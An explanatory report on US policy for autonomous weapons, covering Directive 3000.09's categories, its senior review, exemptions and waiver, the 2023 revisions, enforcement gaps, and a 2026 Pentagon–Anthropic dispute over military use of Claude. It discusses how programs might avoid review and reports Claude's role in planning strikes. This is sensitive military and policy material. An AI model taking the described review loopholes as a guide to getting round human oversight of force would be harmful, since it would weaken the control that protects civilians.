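# Autonomous weapons: a legal ban, a statute on human control, or Pentagon Directive 3000.09

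## Autonomous weapons, human control and the kinds of rule that govern them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. Navies have relied on a few such weapons since the late 1970s, mostly to shoot down missiles in the last seconds before impact, and Russia has reportedly begun to use one to attack targets in Ukraine. People disagree about how much a person must decide before a machine uses force, and about who should set that requirement: the US Defense Department in its internal rules, Congress in a statute, or states together in a treaty.

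A number of news reports have misstated American policy on autonomous weapons. The policy does not ban them, as the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress, pointed out in its *Defense Primer* (March 2026). It also does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who must act before each attack can happen. The service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (April 2026) explains that a person has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself.

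Directive 3000.09 sets out the policy. The Defense Department, which the administration also calls the Department of War, first issued it in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. President Trump ordered another update in June 2026. The 2023 definitions have entered the public debate, as the law and security forum Just Security noted in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, and people on all sides use them loosely.

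### Three types of weapon

The directive, formally titled *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Defense Department, 2023), classifies weapons by what the operator does, regardless of how advanced the machine is.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It can still find, track and rank potential targets, time the shot and steer itself to the target on its own. One example is the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, which is a small drone that circles over an area and then dives and explodes. In earlier versions, an operator flew it for most of the mission and gave up control only at the final dive. According to Just Security, the munition could keep tracking the selected target during the dive even if the radio link failed.

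The Defense Department also counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, though they fit the category less well. Some of them lock on to a target only after launch, when the seeker in the nose switches on and searches for one. These qualify partly because of how people fire them, since crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view at that moment.

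The classification also depends heavily on the phrase "specific target group", which covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. A drone sent after a column that a scout has just spotted is therefore semi-autonomous, while the same drone sent to destroy any tank of a given model is autonomous. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition does not settle whether the drones may then search the area for them one by one, because an operator did select the group, but a machine could no longer recognize it as a group.

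An autonomous weapon attacks targets that no person has individually picked. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, searches for only one kind of signal, enemy radar, and destroys the transmitter. Just Security considers it arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's test. A newer and less certain example is Russia's V2U, a loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous after it appeared in February 2025. It reportedly uses AI to perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, judge that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but that Russia has come closest with the V2U.

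An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also selects and engages targets by itself, but a person watches it and can stop it. The standard example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire 20-millimeter gun that defends ships against missiles. According to the U.S. Navy, the gun autonomously searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages targets, then checks whether it has destroyed them. Sailors switch it into automatic mode and can order it to hold fire. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon expressly includes supervised weapons, though people often assume that the power to stop the gun means it isn't autonomous.

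The same weapon can fall into different categories depending on how a military operates it. The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as supervised by an operator who can intervene, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final decision to attack or abort. Just Security points out that, by his account, users operate a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. Outsiders may be unable to tell which mode was used. After a 2021 UN report on the war in Libya, some analysts concluded that the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had attacked retreating forces autonomously, but its manufacturer disputes this. The Defense Department avoids part of the problem in its own approval process by treating a weapon with both modes as autonomous.

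The directive does not cover some things that a layperson might call autonomous weapons, such as mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed drones and unguided munitions. It excludes mines even though they go off without anyone choosing the victim.

There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organization PAX, defines autonomous weapons as those that detect a target and apply force to it based on sensor inputs instead of direct human input. PAX emphasizes the period after deployment when the weapon can apply force without anyone's direct approval. This is close to the American definition. The wording matters more in borderline cases, such as a missile that locks on after launch.

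### Autonomy is not the same as AI

The Phalanx gun went through operational tests aboard the USS *Bigelow* in 1977 and into production in 1978, according to the Defense Department's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*. It didn't need machine learning, because radar and fixed rules can easily pick out an object closing on a ship at high speed over open water. Britain's defense ministry called its Phalanx guns "automated", according to Tom Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the UK Parliament, although the gun can detect, track and engage targets by itself once a crew has switched it to automatic.

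Software for recognizing targets is about as old, dating from the 1970s, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) findings summarized in the World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017). In 2017 its performance still fell off quickly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. Such software is far better suited to a ship at sea than to a town, which helps explain why the weapons that could acquire and engage targets on their own were mostly defensive.

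Better AI could loosen that limit, which has made the old question urgent. The Defense Department treats AI as a feature that only some weapons have. A weapon with AI must meet the same requirements as any other and also fit the department's AI ethical principles, one of which is that people must be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

AI can also shape an attack that involves no autonomous weapon. A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or plans to people but does not fire anything. If a person approves a target, an ordinary bomb or missile is used to strike it. The American military's main decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, which Bondar and Mande of CSIS describe as built for intelligence and targeting. In the Gaza war, Israel's Lavender generated tens of thousands of potential human targets for operators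 to approve, as Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani recount in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, so its rules for autonomous weapons don't cover this kind of software, though whether they should is now in dispute.

The dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic in early 2026 involved both categories. Anthropic would not allow the military to use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that such weapons may prove critical to national defense but that today's frontier AI is too unreliable to power them. The Congressional Research Service found no public sign that the department was using Claude, or any other frontier model, inside an autonomous weapon. The publicly known uses are analysis and planning. Claude reportedly helped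 to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran, according to the Washington news outlet NOTUS in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle that runs from spotting a target to attacking it. With a human in the loop, a person must act before each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can do either once the weapon is active. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the research institute SIPRI, credits Human Rights Watch with a typology of this relationship between human and weapon. The Congressional Research Service matches the three phrases to the Pentagon's types: semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, operator-supervised weapons have a human on it, and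 the remaining autonomous weapons have a human out of it.

The match is rough, because an operator who selects a formation of tanks has acted only once, and several attacks may follow. Still, the phrases mark a difference in what happens when a person does nothing. If the operator is distracted, a semi-autonomous weapon does not attack, but a Phalanx in automatic mode still fires.

In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not contain that phrase, and the Congressional Research Service states that the directive's requirement of human judgment does not mean a human in the loop. The official's claim is true only if "in the loop" includes the person who decided to launch the weapon, and by that definition almost any weapon would have a human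 in the loop.

The directive requires senior officials to approve certain weapons before development and again before use, so it does not prohibit them. Just Security holds that on a natural reading the US military does not currently authorize the deployment of any offensive fully autonomous weapon. That may well describe current practice, since no such deployment has been reported, but the directive does not rule one out. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing such weapons, though they have said that it may be compelled to if its competitors do.

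### Judgment and control

The directive requires designers to build every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon, according to a 2018 US government paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes. The judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and a person can exercise all of it before launch.

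Many other states want "meaningful human control" instead, a phrase that also has no agreed definition. A person can finish exercising judgment before the weapon moves. Supporters of control, which is a relation between the person and the weapon, want it to hold while the weapon is in use as well as beforehand. Suppose a commander studies a coastline, concludes that only enemy air-defense radars are transmitting there, and sends a Harpy to circle for several hours. The commander has clearly exercised judgment, but it is much harder to say whether anyone has meaningful control in the third hour.

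The difference matters to diplomats. At the March 2026 talks in Geneva, more than 70 states backed a binding standard of "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control" over a weapon's whole life, according to Mako and Al-Thani at the Lieber Institute. The US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

Mako and Al-Thani also read the American standard to mean that commanders and operators must keep the ability to intervene and override. That is stronger than the directive's text. The Defense Department requires clear procedures for switching a system's functions on and off. If a weapon cannot finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or ask for further input. The ability to step in and end an attack under way defines the operator-supervised type, and the department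 does not require it of every autonomous weapon.

### The rules of war that already apply

The law of war binds the people who use a weapon, whatever its level of autonomy. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. They must also take feasible precautions to verify targets and spare civilians, including calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

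Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also obliges the states that joined it to check, before any battle, whether a new weapon would be lawful to use. The United States never ratified that protocol, but the Defense Department requires its own legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and these reviews must cover all applicable domestic and international law.

None of these rules mentions autonomy, but American diplomats argue that they already require human judgment where it matters. Someone has to weigh the expected civilian harm before an attack, which is difficult if the weapon will choose its target two hours after launch, because that person has to predict what conditions will be like by then. The longer the weapon searches and the wider the area, the more the judgment depends on forecasting. A drone looking for vehicles on a road that civilians also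 use requires a lot of forecasting, while a Phalanx requires very little.

A Pentagon directive, an act of Congress or a treaty could settle how much of that forecasting to allow. A directive is an order from the Pentagon's leaders to their own organization, and the executive can rewrite it alone. An act of Congress binds the department until Congress changes it, and in 2026 a Senate panel approved provisions for one, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A treaty binds the states that join it. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that on November 21, 2026, governments in Geneva agreed to open a path toward an international agreement, with most favoring a legally binding one and the United States and Russia reluctant.

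## How Directive 3000.09 decides which weapons may be built

Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons by how the military intends to use them and has no list of forbidden weapons. Some weapons need approval from three senior officials, once before full development and again before troops receive them. Semi-autonomous weapons and several kinds of autonomous weapon are exempt from this senior review. As of May 2022, no weapon had gone through the review.

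Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version of the directive in November 2012. It was the world's first policy on autonomous weapons, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) by Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that later rewrote it and is now at the University of Pennsylvania. The department must review each of its directives after ten years and cancel, extend or revise it. The revised version took effect on January 25, 2023. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update that version.

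### What falls inside the rules

The directive binds every part of the Defense Department and covers weapons from design to use in battle, including those that apply non-lethal force. It does not cover mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand with a laser or a wire, unexploded ordnance, or autonomous systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion is new in the 2023 text. It seems to exempt targeting software such as Maven, but according to Just Security, it is unclear how the policy applies to "agentic" AI, which plans and carries out a series of actions on its own.

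The directive does not require senior review for a program that chooses and attacks computers in an enemy network without anyone's approval. Its cyber exclusion makes no exception for cyberattacks that cause physical damage.

The rules do not cover other agencies. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* notes that the 2023 directive does not apply to the CIA and that the United States had no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons in law enforcement or border control.

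The directive mostly doesn't restrict research. Senior officials first review a weapon when it is about to enter "formal development", which for major programs is Milestone B, the point in Pentagon purchasing when a program has matured its technology and starts engineering a product. Horowitz says the directive doesn't limit research, prototyping or experiments before then. In early 2023 that left out even the most advanced American projects, such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (drones that fly alongside piloted fighters) and the Navy's uncrewed ship Sea Hunter, which Breaking Defense, a trade news outlet, described as still experimental. But a service can't send a prototype to war and still treat it as an experiment, because the 2023 text defines "fielding" as making a weapon available for operational use and expressly includes prototypes.

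### Duties that apply to every weapon

All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons covered by the directive, including those that skip senior review, must meet the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Neither version of the directive defines "appropriate", as Michael Klare observed in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (2023). In practice, the phrase is defined mostly by the directive's related requirements. Whoever authorizes, directs or operates the weapon must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. The military services must train operators in what the weapon can and cannot do, and certify that they have done so. The directive sets no minimum for how long a person must think, how much they must know about the target, or how soon before the attack they must decide.

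According to Horowitz, the directive's drafters deliberately left out "human in the loop" because people use it both for the commander who approves a mission and for the operator who approves a shot. American officials also oppose "meaningful human control", since it implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons receive. For nuclear weapons, however, a separate policy, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to use them.

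The directive requires testers to check a weapon's hardware and software and to try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. The results must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected and keeps its attacks within the time, area and other limits its commander intends. If the weapon uses AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new data. After fielding the weapon, the service must keep monitoring it and test it again when a change in the software or the battlefield calls for it.

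The directive sets no numerical standard for any of these requirements. It requires weapons that "minimize" failures, but its glossary defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. The requirement therefore can't be read as demanding a weapon that never fires. The directive also makes one under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Paul Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, expects this to help answer how safe an autonomous weapon needs to be, in *NOTEWORTHY*, his line-by-line commentary for the Center for a New American Security.

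Designers must protect the weapon against tampering and hacking to a degree that fits the harm a mistaken or hijacked attack could do. The controls must show the system's status and make clear which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs. The 2023 text also calls for technology and data that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. The word "appropriate" qualifies this requirement too. Without that qualifier, the requirement would be hard to meet with deep learning, the technique behind most modern image recognition, because its results are often difficult to explain.

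### The senior review

The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part at both stages. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them before fielding. The service may not develop or field the weapon unless all three officials at that stage approve.

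Before development they are mostly judging a design and a set of plans. They must verify that:

- the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment in the way the military plans to use the weapon;
- the design keeps attacks within the intended time and area;
- the design and the planned use together account for the risk to people and things that are not targets;
- safety, anti-tamper and cybersecurity features keep failures and their consequences to a minimum;
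- plans exist for realistic testing and, where the weapon uses AI, for following the department's AI ethical principles;
- lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review.

Before fielding, the officials need evidence that the plans worked. The service must have shown that its training, procedures and controls allow appropriate human judgment, and tested the weapon's performance under realistic conditions. It also needs a system to detect changes in the environment, the data or troops' use of the weapon that could make it fail. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct bad behavior found in operation. A full legal review replaces the preliminary one.

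An approval covers only the version that officials reviewed. If a later version differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures, it has to go through both stages again. Software approved for finding ships at sea would presumably need a new review before being used to find trucks in a town. People could disagree about which differences are substantial. A standing working group advises the services on whether a weapon needs review, with members from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices and from the Joint Staff.

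A 2022 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, called the process "incredibly rigorous". Horowitz calls it a simple checklist of things that any weapon should satisfy anyway. Both could be right, because the criteria largely repeat existing rules on testing and legality, but a program manager still has to show three of the most senior people in the department, twice, that the weapon meets them, and any one of the three can refuse.

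### Exemptions and the waiver

Four groups of weapons skip the senior review and go through ordinary weapons approval.

- Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode in which the military intends them to work autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons are exempt when they defend bases or vehicles with people in them against attacks that come too fast, or in too great a number, for people to handle. They may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment such as missiles and aircraft.
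- Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels are exempt too, again only against materiel.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some forms of electronic jamming, are exempt whether or not anyone supervises them.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is looser than it appears. Scharre points out that it lacks the condition about fast or massed attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "The word 'defending' is doing a ton of work." Almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. In Kallenborn's example, a robotic dog that carries supplies gets an autonomous cannon for self-defense, wanders near a tank formation and opens fire. This would need no senior approval as long as the robot doesn't target people, even though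 tanks usually have people inside.

Kallenborn reads "defending" very broadly, and the department's lawyers might well reject that reading. The weapon would still need an operator who could stop it, and it would have to pass its tests and an ordinary legal review. But the directive does not define "defending", and the people who want the weapon are the first to apply the word. They must at least record their reasoning, because the 2023 directive calls for a written determination before development and again before fielding whenever a program relies on an exemption.

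The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" if the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries requests it. Human Rights Watch (2023) lists this waiver among the directive's significant loopholes, and Scharre describes it as an escape clause from the whole approval process. The directive does not define an urgent need or put a time limit on the waiver.

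However, the waiver covers only the approvals and their criteria. The directive sets the human-judgment standard and the testing duties elsewhere, and separately requires each service to review its weapons for legality. On a plain reading, a waived weapon must still meet all of these requirements. The waiver removes the check by officials outside the service that wants the weapon.

### Three weapons on the flowchart

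The 2023 directive includes a flowchart that turns these rules into yes-or-no questions. One question is whether an earlier approval covers the weapon or the military intends to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon. The others concern the defensive and non-lethal exemptions. If any answer is yes, the weapon goes through ordinary acquisition. Otherwise, it goes to the senior officials.

The Phalanx, a ship-defense gun, is autonomous but exempt from senior review because sailors supervise it, it shoots at missiles and aircraft, and it protects a crewed ship from attacks that leave only seconds to respond. Horowitz finds human judgment at two levels: a commander authorizes the system's use to protect the ship, and an operator switches it to automatic when there are more threats than people can track. The Navy has used it this way against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. The 2012 rules would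 have required senior approval to mount the same gun on an uncrewed ship, but that requirement ended in 2023. If the Navy wanted the gun to select people as targets, such as attackers climbing over the rail, the exemption would no longer apply.

A pilot selects one enemy aircraft and fires an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, which finishes the attack without further help. Because a person chose the target, the directive classes the weapon as semi-autonomous, and it needs no senior review.

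Horowitz then imagines a successor with an AI-based seeker, for use where the enemy has jammed communications. A commander authorizes force, an operator launches the missile, and the missile looks for a target with computer vision. Nobody can call it back after launch. Horowitz argues that people make the same decisions as with the AIM-120, and that only the seeker is smarter. That is a fair argument that the missile can meet the human-judgment standard. Whether it needs senior review depends instead on what the operator selected. If the operator chose a particular flight of bombers and the seeker only has to find it again, the missile is still semi-autonomous. If the seeker may attack any bomber of the right type, the missile is autonomous, and it needs both approvals because it is not defending anything on the exempt list.

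**A loitering munition that finds vehicles by itself.** Suppose a brigade wants a small drone that can circle over a few square miles for an hour and dive on any armored vehicle it recognizes. The drone is autonomous because "any armored vehicle" is a class of target, not a specific group. It is also lethal and used for attack rather than defense, so every answer on the flowchart is no. If an operator could abort the dive, the drone would be operator-supervised but still not exempt, because the exemption for supervised weapons covers only defensive ones.

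The officials would want to know whether the drone stays within its assigned area and hour, what it does when the hour ends, and how often it mistakes a bus or an ambulance for a troop carrier. Approval is far from certain. As a rule of thumb, Horowitz considers autonomy easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield. Software can identify warships and aircraft quite accurately, but ground combat involves so many different objects and situations that he expects an autonomous tank to need a lot of human oversight and a narrower mission.

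The brigade could avoid the review by having an operator approve each vehicle the drone attacks. The directive classifies a weapon by how the military *intends* it to function, so the manufacturer might not have to remove the drone's ability to attack without that approval. Commanders would need specific approval to use or modify the drone in a way that falls outside the exemptions, and this rule would keep it in the semi-autonomous category. The exempt drone may therefore differ from one that needs review only by a software setting and an order.

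### What changed in 2023

The updated directive keeps the central standard, the two-stage review and the basic definitions from the Defense Department's 2012 text. Horowitz called it "not a major policy change" when he announced it, Breaking Defense reported. Lauren Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, likewise judged that it brought clarity more than substantial change. But the document grew from 15 pages to 24, and some of the edits affect which weapons need approval.

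| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an attack | The time frame the commander intends | The time frame, the geographic area and other relevant limits |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that the weapon works as expected | To provide "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Exempt supervised weapons | Those defending crewed bases and platforms | Also remote weapons on a defensive network, and weapons defending uncrewed vehicles |
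| Changes to an approved weapon | No rule on a new senior review | A new senior review if the changes are substantial |
| Specific target group | No definition | A particular formation, not a class or model |
| Loss of communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform needs senior approval if it could then pick new targets | No specific rule |
| Waiver | The three reviewing officials request it, and it cannot cover the legal review | Any one of four officials may request it, with no exception for the legal review |

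Scharre considers the definition of a specific target group the most significant clarification because it affects what counts as an autonomous weapon. He reads the new geographic limit to mean that the department can no longer field an autonomous weapon without bounds on both time and space. But the directive lets the commander decide how large those bounds are.

Dropping the rule on lost communications probably changed less than it seems to. Under the 2012 text, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform needed senior approval if it could start choosing its own targets when the radio link failed. Under the new text, such a weapon would presumably count as having an autonomous mode, and so would need senior review.

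The exemption for networked defense is a bigger change. Under the 2012 rules, a supervised weapon could skip review only if it was in the same place as the people it protected, who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Now the operator can be somewhere else. On Breaking Defense's reading, the weapon may still fire after the network fails, when the distant operator can't see what is happening or give orders. That could save lives if an enemy jams the network just before a missile attack, but it could also kill people if the weapon fires by mistake, as Patriot air-defense launchers did in 2003. The directive still requires a design that lets operators intervene, but it doesn't specify what the weapon must do when they can't.

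The 2012 directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further intervention by a "human operator", and the 2023 version dropped the word "human". *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* argues, against Scharre, that this changes the definition. Scharre's reply is that the glossary defines an operator as "a person". That seems right for the current text, but the requirement that the operator be human now depends on that one glossary entry.

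### Added restraint or an easier route to approval

Klare describes two readings of the revision. In one, the Pentagon tightened its requirements by writing the AI ethical principles into the directive and creating a working group to support the reviews. Scharre's commentary gives more evidence for this reading. Reviewers must now consider the risk to non-targets, and approved weapons need a new review after substantial changes. Every program must also document why it did or did not need approval, which makes it less likely that a weapon requiring approval will be missed.

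On the other reading, the directive shows developers how to get weapons approved. Klare notes that "sufficient confidence" appears six times in the new text and never in the old one, and infers that designers can expect approval if they methodically check off the requirements. Scharre told Breaking Defense that under the 2012 version it wasn't clear whom to ask or how to start a review. Now an office receives requests, a working group answers questions, and developers have a chart to follow. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, concluded that the directive is "not a policy of self-restraint" and does nothing to curb proliferation.

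The two readings fit different parts of the document. A weapon that goes to the senior officials must meet more requirements than it did in 2012, but fewer weapons need their review, and the waiver is easier to request. The second reading probably describes the practical effect better, because the revision also tried to remove an informal restraint. According to Horowitz, many people inside the Pentagon had believed that the directive prohibited autonomous weapons, and the revision was partly an attempt to correct them. Horowitz thinks it did not fully succeed, and complained in 2025 that the same myths were still slowing the military down. Horowitz and Wareham mostly agree about what the directive permits but disagree about whether that is good.

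### The record of reviews

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Breaking Defense suggested that either no program had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality to need the review, or the deputy secretary had waived it for any that did. The first explanation is more likely, because the exemptions cover many weapons and many autonomous projects were still in the laboratory. In May 2022 Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*.

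Pentagon officials then stopped answering questions. On January 30, 2023, five days after the new directive took effect, they told groups affiliated with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that they could not comment on specific weapons. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports that they gave DefenseScoop the same response several times that year, without explaining why. The one exception was a senior official who said at a conference that August, "We have started that process", but could not elaborate because the matter was "not unclassified".

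The review has probably now been used, though one anonymous remark is weak evidence. The official may have meant that a weapon was under review, or only that the new review process was operating. The change in the Pentagon's answers also suggests this. If nothing were under review, the department could have repeated its 2019 statement, although officials sometimes refuse to answer any such question so that a later refusal reveals nothing.

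In the defense policy act for fiscal 2025, Congress required a yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons. The report must list the weapons that the department has approved, is still reviewing, has refused or has granted a waiver, with dates for the approvals and waivers, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory. The reports, required through 2029, must be unclassified but may have a classified annex (DefenseScoop, 2024). The fiscal 2026 act also gives the department 30 days to tell the defense committees about each waiver, including the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, according to the Observatory's summary.

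These reports could settle most of the uncertainty for members of Congress, but the public may learn much less if the department puts the names in the annex. When the Congressional Research Service described the reporting duties in March 2026, it did not name any weapon that had passed, failed or bypassed the review.

Just Security points to reported projects that might eventually produce a fully autonomous weapon, such as Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis. The 2023 rules would require both approvals or a waiver if the Navy wanted the jet skis to hunt enemy boats on their own, but not if it wanted them only to defend other uncrewed vessels, with an operator able to stop them.

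## What a directive binds, and who can change it

Under Directive 3000.09, the Navy would need senior approval for an autonomous jet ski that hunts enemy boats. A deputy secretary of defense signed the directive in 2023, and the secretary or the deputy can replace it without asking Congress. The president can also order them to replace it. This does little to weaken the directive inside the Pentagon, which runs on orders of this kind, but it means the directive restrains the department's staff much more than its leaders.

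Other kinds of rule differ in who can change them and in what happens when someone breaks them.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Who can waive or end it | What can follow a breach | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | The secretary or deputy secretary of defense | Defense Department staff and troops | The same officials, or the president by order | Discipline, dismissal or an inspector general's inquiry | Usually the text, but little about how officials apply it |
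| Presidential memorandum | The president | Executive agencies | The president | Dismissal | The text, unless it is classified |
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | The department and its leaders | Congress, or officials if the act lets them waive it | Hearings, loss of funds, sometimes a lawsuit | The text and any public reports it requires |
| Supply contract | The department and a company | The parties | The parties together, and the department can usually end it alone | A claim for money, or no further supply | Usually very little |
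| Treaty | States | The states that join | Each state can usually withdraw | Mostly pressure from other states | The text and many of the meetings |

The Pentagon did not have to publish a draft of the directive or invite comments, because federal rulemaking law exempts military functions. The directive binds the companies that build weapons only through their contracts. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI rules, classifies the directive as applying mainly to the government.

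Human Rights Watch noticed that the 2023 text replaced "shall", which signals a legal obligation, with "will". A Pentagon official told campaigners that the department was following its style guide and had not meant to change anything. The edit probably matters little, because subordinates have to obey the deputy secretary whichever verb the directive uses, and an outsider cannot sue under either wording.

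An act of Congress binds the secretary as well as the staff. Once Congress codifies a policy, meaning it puts the policy into a statute, the department can no longer drop it on its own. The effect depends on the drafting, since Congress can include a waiver so broad that officials keep most of their freedom.

A contract is weaker because the government can end most of its contracts at will under a standard clause. A company that sues for breach can usually win only money, not a court order requiring the military to comply.

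### What happens when someone breaks the rules

The Uniform Code of Military Justice makes it a crime for service members to violate a lawful general order or neglect their duties. But military courts have read the first offense to cover only orders that directly govern individual conduct, not those that just give guidance. Most of Directive 3000.09 assigns tasks to offices, such as testing a weapon or running a working group, so prosecutors would have trouble building a case on it alone. An operator who launched a drone outside the area a commander had set would be more likely to face a court-martial, for disobeying the commander.

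Most of the officials who approve autonomous weapons are civilians, so the military code does not normally apply to them. The secretary can reprimand them and the president can fire them, but neither penalty is much of a threat to officials who break the directive because the secretary wants them to.

The Defense Department's inspector general can investigate whether officials followed a directive, publish the findings and recommend changes, but cannot punish anyone. In December 2025 the inspector general reported that Secretary Pete Hegseth had broken a department instruction by using a personal phone and the messaging app Signal to send nonpublic information about strikes in Yemen. Hegseth called the report an exoneration and stayed in office.

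The secretary can also stop an investigation that involves sensitive operational plans or intelligence, but must then give Congress an explanation. The president can remove the inspector general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the department's inspector general and more than a dozen others without the 30 days' notice to Congress that a statute requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone, so the executive may face few consequences even for breaking a statute.

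Congress has a stronger tool in its control of money. It can forbid the department to spend anything on a particular weapon or practice. The Antideficiency Act makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully spend funds that Congress has not made available, so the people who sign contracts and payments are personally at risk. But limits in the yearly spending acts generally lapse unless Congress renews them, and prosecutions are almost unheard of. In 2014 the Defense Department sent five Guantánamo detainees to Qatar in exchange for a captured American soldier, without giving Congress 30 days' notice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, concluded that year that the department had broken a spending limit, but nobody was charged.

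For autonomous weapons, Congress has so far relied mostly on reports, which inform it about a weapon but don't stop it. Besides the yearly list of weapons and the notices of waivers, the defense policy act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary to tell the defense committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, and to explain it. These duties are in statutes, so the department can't remove them by rewriting the directive. But it might still be able to report less, because the yearly list depends heavily on the senior review. If a new directive exempted more weapons from that review, fewer of them might appear on the list.

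People outside the government can seldom get a court to enforce any of these rules. A plaintiff must show that the violation caused them a concrete injury, and a campaign group that objects to a weapon usually can't. Someone wounded by the weapon could, but would face other obstacles. Courts generally treat internal policies like the directive as instructions to subordinates, which give outsiders no rights. The main statute for suing federal agencies doesn't cover military authority exercised in the field in time of war.

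Judges are also reluctant to review decisions about targets. After American cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in 1998, its owners sued and denied any connection to terrorism. The full federal appeals court in Washington rejected the suit in 2010 because deciding it would have meant second-guessing the president's choice of target. A statute on autonomous weapons would not remove these obstacles unless Congress also gave particular people a right to sue.

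A company that loses government business has a much easier path into court, and in 2026 one took it.

### The order to accept "any lawful use"

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The usage policy for the Defense Department was looser than the commercial one. It permitted offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and what the court called "lethal autonomous warfare".

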